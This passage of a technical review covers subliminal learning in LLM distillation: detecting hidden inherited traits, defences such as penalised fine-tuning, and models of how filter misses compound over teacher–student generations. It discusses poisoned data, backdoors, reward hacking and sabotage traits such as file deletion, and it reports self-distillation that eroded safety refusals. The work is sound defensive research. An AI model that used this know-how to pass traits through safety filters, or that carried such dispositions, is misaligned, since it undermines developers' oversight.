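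In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tracked traits throughout training and saw some rise sharply and then fall back. A developer who tests only the finished trial student could therefore miss a trait that the real student would still have if its training stopped earlier. The trial should also use the intended mixture of data. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) explains that clean data can bring out a trait that the lot alone doesn't teach.

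The hardest part is knowing what to ask, because a developer who has never thought of deletion won't include tasks where the student could delete something. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called weight lens, which reads the trait from the trial student's parameters instead. It identified the trait of nearly every student tested, including some traits that never appeared in the images generated with the student's help. The traits in these tests were simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, which are easier to name than a disposition to sabotage.

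### Comparing several datasets from one teacher

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for an unknown trait by training several student models. One teacher model generates datasets for different tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset. They then compare how training changed each copy's parameters. Changes that reflect useful skills should vary from task to task, but a trait that affects everything the teacher generates should appear in every copy's changes to about the same degree.

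Their method, STIFLE, averages the updates and then divides by how much they vary. In symbols, if Δ̄ is the average update and S the matrix of variances and covariances between datasets, the estimated trait direction is proportional to

S⁻¹Δ̄

Suppose four updates contain these amounts of a trait and a skill:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
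|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill | 1 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

The average update points mostly towards the skill, but dividing it by the variance gives an estimate that points almost entirely towards the trait. The amounts of trait and skill are uncorrelated in this example, so this division gives the same answer as the full matrix formula.

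Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true trait direction under three assumptions. The trait must appear in every update more consistently than any skill does. Its strength must be unrelated to how much of each skill a dataset teaches. The datasets must differ enough for their peculiarities to cancel out in the average.

They tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including number lists, lists of names, mathematics and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the trait direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the student's update. In the tasks where they measured performance, some amount of subtraction removed the animal preference without harming the student's work. Subtracting several times too much made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a developer could discover the trait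 without guessing it first.

The conditions were favourable because the same system prompt gave the teacher its preference in every task, which made the trait consistent by design. A backdoor that appears only in one kind of task would break the assumption that the trait is consistent across tasks. The method also always returns some direction, and a harmless habit such as a terse writing style could be just as consistent as a dangerous one, so someone has to amplify the direction and interpret the result.

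In the deletion experiment, results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% between runs, and a developer would hardly dismiss the runs at the top of that range. These results count against Egan and colleagues' argument that a trait which transfers erratically is less of a threat because students won't inherit it reliably.

### Checks before any training

Finding the signal in the data itself would take fewer resources, and the obvious way to try is to compare the lot with text from a clean teacher. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by a teacher that prefers pandas from ordinary lists. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random panda list above a random ordinary one) was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50. They concluded that the two sets are not meaningfully separable.

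That is true of single lists but may not be of whole lots. If the researchers had tested the classifier on 10,000 new lists of each kind, its standard error would have been about 0.004, and a score of 0.53 would have been strong evidence of a difference. Even then, the developer would know only that the teachers differ. Teachers can differ in many harmless ways, and the score doesn't show which difference will change the student.

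A gradient check estimates which traits the data would push the starting model toward. The developer calculates the average first training step over the whole lot, without taking it, and compares its direction with the vectors for traits they suspect. Hadley and Gultepe found a detectable match when the teacher had been given the trait by steering, but they report no such match when it had been given by prompting, which is more common. They could not detect the trait from the model's activations on the data in either case.

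Other methods also work only within limits. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports that a model that has not yet had chat training can recognise signals from its own model family, but not from others. The paper does not show that the method works when the auditor has no list of suspected intentions. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC above 0.99 for traits stored in the part of the model that chooses words. Conditional behaviour stored deeper in the network remains a risk, and a habit such as sabotaging code only for certain users would probably be stored there.

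### Preventing the transfer

The simplest precaution is to use a teacher and student with different starting models. This requires no knowledge of the trait and blocks most of the transfer in the number experiments. It offers less protection when the prompts are broad, and little when a reader could see the bad influence in the text, as with the reasoning about tests. It may also be impractical for a developer whose best teacher and intended student come from the same family.

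Penalised fine-tuning keeps the shared model but discourages the student from drifting. In the version that Yanagisawa and colleagues call liminal training, the student minimises

imitation loss + λ × divergence from the original model

The divergence compares the two models' predictions for each word of the training text. The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. The penalty worked better early in training than late, probably because preventing a trait is easier than removing it.

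Yanagisawa and colleagues tested this on worked solutions that animal-loving teachers wrote for school mathematics problems. The table gives, in percentage points, the average rise in the probability of naming the animal and the gain in mathematics accuracy.

| Student | Trait, ordinary training | Trait, with penalty | Mathematics, ordinary training | Mathematics, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
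| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0 | −0.1 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3 | −0.1 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.3 | 4.1 | 23.9 | 25.4 |

The students kept most of the benefit of the data, though Llama lost seven points of its gain in mathematics. Only Gemma had acquired much of the trait to begin with, and nearly a third of that increase remained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about constraints on training, so a developer should check that a penalty helps in their own setting before relying on it.

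Two alternatives did worse in the same comparison. Rewording the prompts left much of the transfer intact. Freezing some of the student's layers only partly reduced the transfer and made the student worse at mathematics.

A developer who knows the trait can use more precise remedies, such as subtracting its steering vector or excluding the few words in each item that would differ between teachers with different preferences. They can also leave the teacher's system prompt in the training examples, so that the student links the behaviour to that prompt. This is why the honest programming answers reduced cheating when the instruction to cheat stayed in the examples. Each lot should therefore come with a record of the exact prompt behind each item, since an inspector can't recover a deleted instruction from the text.

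Penalised fine-tuning and changing the base model don't require knowledge of the trait, although Egan and colleagues say that all earlier defences do. Those two methods and STIFLE are the main options for an unknown trait, and all three have been tested mainly on favourite animals. Dang and colleagues recommend testing the teacher as well as the student on ambiguous tasks. The teacher can be tested before it writes any items, and a habit of deleting files it could archive is much easier to spot in the teacher's own behaviour than in its plan for recording a load test.

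## How filter errors add up over generations of distillation

A student can become the next teacher. The developer filters the text this new teacher writes, trains another student on what remains, and may repeat this many times. Each round is one generation. The teacher changes every generation, and its defect rate depends partly on what the filter missed in the previous one.

### A simple recurrence

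A small model with invented numbers illustrates what can happen. Suppose a teacher writes defects at rate p, and filtering lowers this to the residual rate q. The student trained on the filtered data then writes defects at the rate

p(next) = b + k × q

Here b is the rate of misbehaviour that arises in each generation even when the training data is clean, and k is how strongly training amplifies defects in the data. With k = 1, a student trained on data with 0.1% defects produces defects at a rate of 0.1% + b.

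When defects are rare, q is close to p × m/(1 − f), where m is the filter's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. Each generation therefore adds b and multiplies the previous defect rate by

multiplier = km / (1 − f)

If the multiplier is below 1, the defect rate settles at b/(1 − multiplier). If it is above 1, the rate grows until defects are no longer rare and the approximation fails. The table shows one case of each kind, both with f = 1%.

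| Generation | k = 1, m = 10%, b = 0.01% | k = 5, m = 30%, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.020% | 0.015% |
| 2 | 0.012% | 0.023% |
| 5 | 0.011% | 0.080% |
| 10 | 0.011% | 0.64% |

In the first case, the first teacher's high defect rate has little effect after about three generations, and b determines nearly all of the remaining rate. In the second, the filter removes 70% of the defects in each generation, but training multiplies the rest by five, so the rate rises about 64-fold.

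With k = 1, the multiplier stays below 1 for any filter that flags a larger share of defects than of good items, but a weak filter can still let the defect rate settle far above b. The weakest guard model that Karne tested had a miss rate of 96%, which gives a multiplier of 0.97 and a defect rate that settles at 33 times b. With k = 5, the miss rate has to be below about 20% to keep the defect rate from growing.

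### How strongly training amplifies a trait

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on k in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misalignment or superstitious optimism, and then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' unfiltered answers. A judge model scored each trait from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model with the trait.

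When each cycle started again from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. Amplification was also fragile, as one model's optimism grew when the researchers created the trait with 24 examples but died out when they used 26. The most optimistic model ended up answering almost entirely in emojis, which even a crude filter would catch. These results suggest that k is usually 1 or less. With enough data, one trait persisted for at least 20 cycles, so k can stay close to 1 for a long time.

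The exception was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. In each cycle, the favoured answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each cycle also started from the latest model's parameters, traits reliably grew stronger and sometimes became extreme. Starting each cycle from the original model mostly prevented this.

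Roe and colleagues measured how strongly a model expressed a trait that was present throughout its training data. The recurrence applies to data in which perhaps one item in 10,000 is bad, and k may be different for such data. Experiments on diluted data suggest that k could be much lower, or higher if the bad items share a marker.

In a smaller experiment, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*) found more growth. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on biographies it had written itself, for five generations, and measured the gap between men and women in how accurately it recognised their professions. In the main comparison, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 when training continued from the latest model, and to 17.9 when it restarted from the base model. With a different way of prompting for biographies, the order reversed, and the final scores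 were 13.5 for continued training and 18.9 for restarting. The experiment is therefore better evidence that bias grows than that restarting is a remedy. In the main comparison, the gap had already widened after one generation of continued training, while accuracy on a general knowledge test had barely moved, so a developer who tracked only general ability would have missed the change.

The value of k also depends on the trait. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to give similar outputs across related inputs or repeated samples. They used 108 models that had already learned some form of misbehaviour. The methods generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy, so a k averaged over all three traits would not be accurate for any of them.

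### Safety lost without any defects

The recurrence treats b as small and constant, and several experiments contradict this. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with models that gave safe answers to 20 harmful requests. The method was as follows:

1. The model answers a request.
2. It predicts each token of that answer twice, once with a short cue added to the request, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and once without it.
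3. A training step brings the prediction without the cue closer to the prediction with it.
4. The updated model repeats the process.

The researchers then tested the models on 440 other unsafe requests. In the version where the models wrote their answers with the cue "Excellent" in view, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. It reached only 47 to 57% in the version where they wrote their answers without seeing the cue. The control cue, "Do not help with my request", did not make the models less safe.

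The reported figures come from the training stage with the highest scores, so they show how bad the effect can get. Each round was also a single small update on one answer, far less than training on a filtered lot of a million items. As the models became less safe, some of their later answers were presumably harmful, and no safety filter removed them. Randomly generated harmless requests did not cause the effect, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found harmless requests that did by calculating how each would shift the model.

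Other forms of self-training also erode safety. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates in three model families fell by about 25 percentage points, to between 70 and 75%, over 500 steps of training on tasks the models largely set themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding model fine-tuned only on problems it had solved correctly. It behaved safely 52% of the time, compared with 64% for a version trained on the same kind of problems by reinforcement learning. Both were less safe than before training.

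In these cases, a perfect filter might have found nothing to remove in the coding data, but the next teacher would still have been worse. A developer can estimate b by training a student on the cleanest available data and testing it in every generation. If b is 5%, reducing the filter's miss rate from 10% to 1% will make almost no difference.

### Falling recall

The miss rate can also change, even if the filter stays the same. In the earlier example, a million items contain 990 obvious defects and 10 hidden ones, and the filter misses 1% of the obvious defects and all of the hidden ones. Suppose k is 1 for both kinds, b is 0 and false alarms are negligible.

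| Generation | Obvious defects per million | Hidden defects per million | Filter's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 10 | 98% |
| 2 | 9.9 | 10 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |

The filter performs as before on each kind of defect, but its overall recall falls because the first pass removes nearly all the defects it can detect.

If k is 2, the hidden defects double every generation. The overall multiplier in the first generation is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, which looks very safe, but after ten generations there are about 10,000 hidden defects per million. In the long run, the kind of defect with the largest multiplier determines the total, however rare it was at first.

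Testing the filter on the same mix of planted defects each time would not expose the problem, because measured recall would stay at 98%. The test needs defects that the developer has found in each new generation's output by some other means.

A stricter version of the same judge may not help either. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that repeatedly generates data, has a fallible verifier accept or reject each item, and retrains on the accepted items. In the paper's theory, which uses linear regression, the verifier rejects data too far from its own estimate of the truth. With enough data, each round multiplies the model's distance from that estimate by at most a constant ρ, which is less than 1. If ρ is 0.8, at most 11% of the original distance remains after ten rounds. Stricter rejection makes the model converge faster,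 but still to the verifier's estimate.

A slightly biased verifier can therefore improve the model at first, by removing random errors, and later hold it back or make it worse. Yi, Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small image model that began with 500 real handwritten digits and was retrained for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. The model made lasting improvements with verifiers trained on many real digits, but plateaued early or declined with weaker ones. If a safety judge gives high scores to some form of sabotage, repeated filtering could likewise make that sabotage more common in the teacher's output. This is an analogy, since the theory covers numerical estimates rather than unsafe behaviour.

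### The accumulated risk of accepting a bad lot

Sampling errors also add up. Suppose an inspector samples one lot per generation and has a 10% chance of accepting a lot at the tolerance limit. If ten successive lots are all at that limit, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

To keep the total risk across ten lots at 5%, the consumer's risk β for each lot has to be 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.51%. For a plan that allows no defects, the sample size is proportional to −ln β, so each sample must be about 1.8 times as large as one designed for a 5% risk per lot. At a tolerance limit of 0.1%, the sample grows from 2,995 items to 5,273.

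Good lots then fail more often. If every lot has a defect rate of 0.01%, a sample of 5,273 is clean 59% of the time, and all ten samples are clean only 0.5% of the time. A plan that samples about 14,100 items per lot and allows up to five defects keeps both total risks within 5%.

The 65% figure applies to ten equally bad lots, but in a chain of teachers, accepting a bad lot also affects later lots. With k = 5, m = 30% and a first teacher at 0.01%, the defect rate after filtering rises from 0.003% in the first lot to about 0.04% in the seventh. An inspector who reads 2,995 items from each filtered lot has a 95% chance of finding at least one defect in the first seven samples. A running count across generations is therefore a good way to notice growth in recognisable defects while they are still rare.

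### Model collapse and fresh data

Before researchers studied the transfer of unsafe traits, their main concern about repeated training on generated data was model collapse, the gradual loss of quality and variety when each model trains on the output of the last. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe how common patterns take up more of the data in each round while rare ones disappear. They treat subliminal learning as separate because an inherited trait need not make the model perform worse. They suggest studying whether such traits survive several rounds. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) sorts the earlier work by whether models train on synthetic data alone, keep access to real data, or train on a contaminated mixture. The theoretical results for synthetic data alone predict collapse.

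Collapse could remove rare defects as well as rare skills. In the simplest theory Xie and Hu describe, a model trained only on its own output ends up producing a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. A behaviour that starts at 0.01% would have a 99.99% chance of vanishing and a 0.01% chance of becoming the model's only output. The recurrence for p follows only the average, so it leaves out this randomness.

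Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculated in February how fresh human data changes the outcome. They reduce a language model to a table of next-token probabilities estimated by counting. Let R_t be the expected squared distance between generation t's probabilities and the true ones, α the share of newly collected human data, and n the number of samples in each training set. Then

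R_t = R_0 + [(n − 1)/n] × (1 − α)² × R_(t−1)

The first term is the sampling error that every generation adds, and the second is the error it inherits. For a large n, the formula gives these long-run errors:

| Share of fresh human data | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| 0% | n × R_0 (total collapse) |
| 10% | 5.3 × R_0 |
| 25% | 2.3 × R_0 |
| 50% | 1.3 × R_0 |

If the training sets keep growing and the share of fresh data never falls below some fixed minimum, the error shrinks to zero. Without fresh data, no amount of generated text brings the error below R_0. Reusing the original human data does not change this, although training on all the data accumulated so far limits the long-run error to about 2.6 × R_0.

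Bakshi and Chakraborty then add a fallible filter that tries to remove synthetic text. It wrongly removes a share e₁ of the human text and passes a share e₂ of the synthetic text. The share of human text after filtering is

α′ = α(1 − e₁) / [α(1 − e₁) + (1 − α)e₂]

This has the same form as the residual defect rate. The error follows a similar recurrence:

R_t = u × V + (1 − u) × (1 − α′)² × R_(t−1)

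Here u is the average of 1 divided by the number of surviving items, and V is the variance of a single sample, so R_0 = V/n. The filter reduces the inherited error by raising the share of human text, but increases the new sampling error by leaving fewer items.

Either effect can be larger. Suppose α is 10%, e₁ is 1% and e₂ is 10%. Filtering raises the share of human text to 52% but keeps only 19% of the items. The long-run error is then about 6.8 × R_0, compared with 5.3 × R_0 without a filter. If the developer collects enough extra text to restore the original training size, the error falls to 1.3 × R_0. A developer who uses a strict filter over many generations should therefore replace the text the filter removes.

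The theory covers a filter that separates human from synthetic text, and it assumes that the filter's mistakes do not depend on the text's content, whereas a safety filter's mistakes do. The illustrative recurrence for defects can still include fresh data. If a share α of each training set is new and free of defects, the multiplier becomes (1 − α)km/(1 − f). In the growing case, with k = 5 and m = 30%, more than 34% of the data has to be fresh to stop the growth. This works only if the harm depends on the share of defects rather than their number, which was not the case in the backdoor experiments.

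### An owl preference over ten generations

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) extended the subliminal learning experiment from one generation to ten. The first teacher was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 90 examples to prefer owls. Each student started as a fresh copy of the original Qwen, trained on its teacher's filtered number lists, and then wrote the lists for the next student. The researchers ran three lineages.

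They measured the preference by how often a model mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal, and with an internal probe. The probe measured how far the model's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction associated with teachers with the owl preference. To avoid a circular test, they calculated that direction for each lineage from the teachers of the other two lineages.

| Generation | Answers that mention owls | Internal probe, relative to the first teacher |
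|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.71–0.80 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.56–0.58 |

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, but all three lineages still showed the trait in their behaviour after ten rounds of a filter that let no words through.

The decay also slowed, contrary to what a constant k would imply. The rate of owl mentions fell by about 14% per generation between generations one and five, and by about 7% per generation between five and ten. If the faster decline had continued, only about 14% of the tenth generation's answers would have mentioned owls. The probe's signal closely followed a power law, falling by about 7% with each doubling of the number of generations. If that continued, 45% of the original signal would remain after 100 generations, but ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would eventually vanish or level off.

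When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, which they had used throughout training, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but the probe stayed positive on every question, at 26 to 29% of the first teacher's value. The researchers also steered the original model with the average difference in activations between it and each tenth-generation student. With this steering and no system prompt, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, so the students still carried the trait.

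The experiments tested only one harmless and very strong preference, using one model, low-rank training, and a restart from the same original model each time. Vo and colleagues also chose two of the three lineages because their teachers wrote many usable number lists. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a separate lineage whose teacher mostly wrote words, so few lists passed the filter that the trait did not reach the next generation. The decay rates therefore describe these three lineages, and a typical lineage could lose the trait sooner.

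The main difficulty for the recurrence is that the filtered lists contain no visible defects. Since q is zero, k × q is also zero, and the whole effect has to be included in b, which then depends on the previous teacher. A model of inherited traits would need to track the teacher's disposition as well as the defects in its data.

### Two theories of repeated distillation

Two overlapping groups of physicists proposed such models in 2026. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, published theirs in August. Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, followed in October. In both, requests are either ordinary or hazardous, and a model either answers or refuses. Reliability R is the share of ordinary requests it answers, and safety S is the share of hazardous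 requests it refuses. The two are linked by

logit(R) + logit(S) = K

where logit(u) is ln[u/(1 − u)]. The number K measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. A model that answers 95% of ordinary requests and refuses 90% of hazardous ones has a K of about 5.1. If its developer makes it more cautious without improving K, so that it refuses 99% of hazardous requests, it will answer only 63% of ordinary ones.

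The August paper assumes that the alignment strength, the term that pulls a student's responses towards its teacher's during distillation, is weak. It also assumes that each student starts with a K that is a fixed fraction lower than its teacher's, because the student is smaller, and with the same tendency to refuse. Three long-run outcomes are possible: the models lose the ability to tell requests apart, keep it at a stable level, or keep it only if the first teacher's K was above a threshold.

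The October paper allows any alignment strength and compares two ways of starting a student. If every student starts from the same initial model, the theory reduces to the illustrative recurrence without a filter. Each student then answers a share b + k × p of hazardous requests, where p is its teacher's share and k is always below 1. In one of the paper's examples, b is 2.7% and k is 0.37, so the share settles at about 4.3% however safe the first teacher was.

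If each student instead starts with a shrunken version of its teacher's parameters, the outcome depends on how much it loses. With alignment strength γ, the critical loss is

tanh γ / (1 + tanh γ)

For γ = 0.9 the critical loss is 42%, and it can never exceed 50%. When the loss is above the critical value, the models end up answering half of ordinary requests and half of hazardous ones. When it is lower, a first teacher that distinguishes the two well enough passes on a stable ability to do so. Other first teachers can lead to models that answer nearly everything, refuse nearly everything, or even answer hazardous requests and refuse ordinary ones. With no loss at all, these tendencies grow without limit, so a chain can become perfectly safe and reliable or completely unsafe, depending on the first teacher. The August paper predicts that K always levels off, because it assumes some loss in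 every generation.

These predictions loosely match the results of Roe and colleagues, who found that traits held steady or faded when each cycle restarted from the original model and grew when DPO continued from the latest one. But the theories describe imitation, and DPO is a different kind of training. Both theory papers use published data on refusals to check only the trade-off within a single model, and nobody has tested their predictions about later generations. Neither theory includes a filter, so developers can't use either one to work out what miss rate they could tolerate.

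Both also follow a single line of teachers and students, while real models often learn from several others. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) analyses models that train on one another's output as well as their own. For an isolated model, having people select more of its synthetic data always improves its long-run alignment with their preferences. When several models share data, more human selection can have less effect or make alignment worse, because each model's changes come back to it through the others. A developer who mixes data from several teachers therefore can't find the long-run defect rate by calculating a multiplier for each teacher separately.
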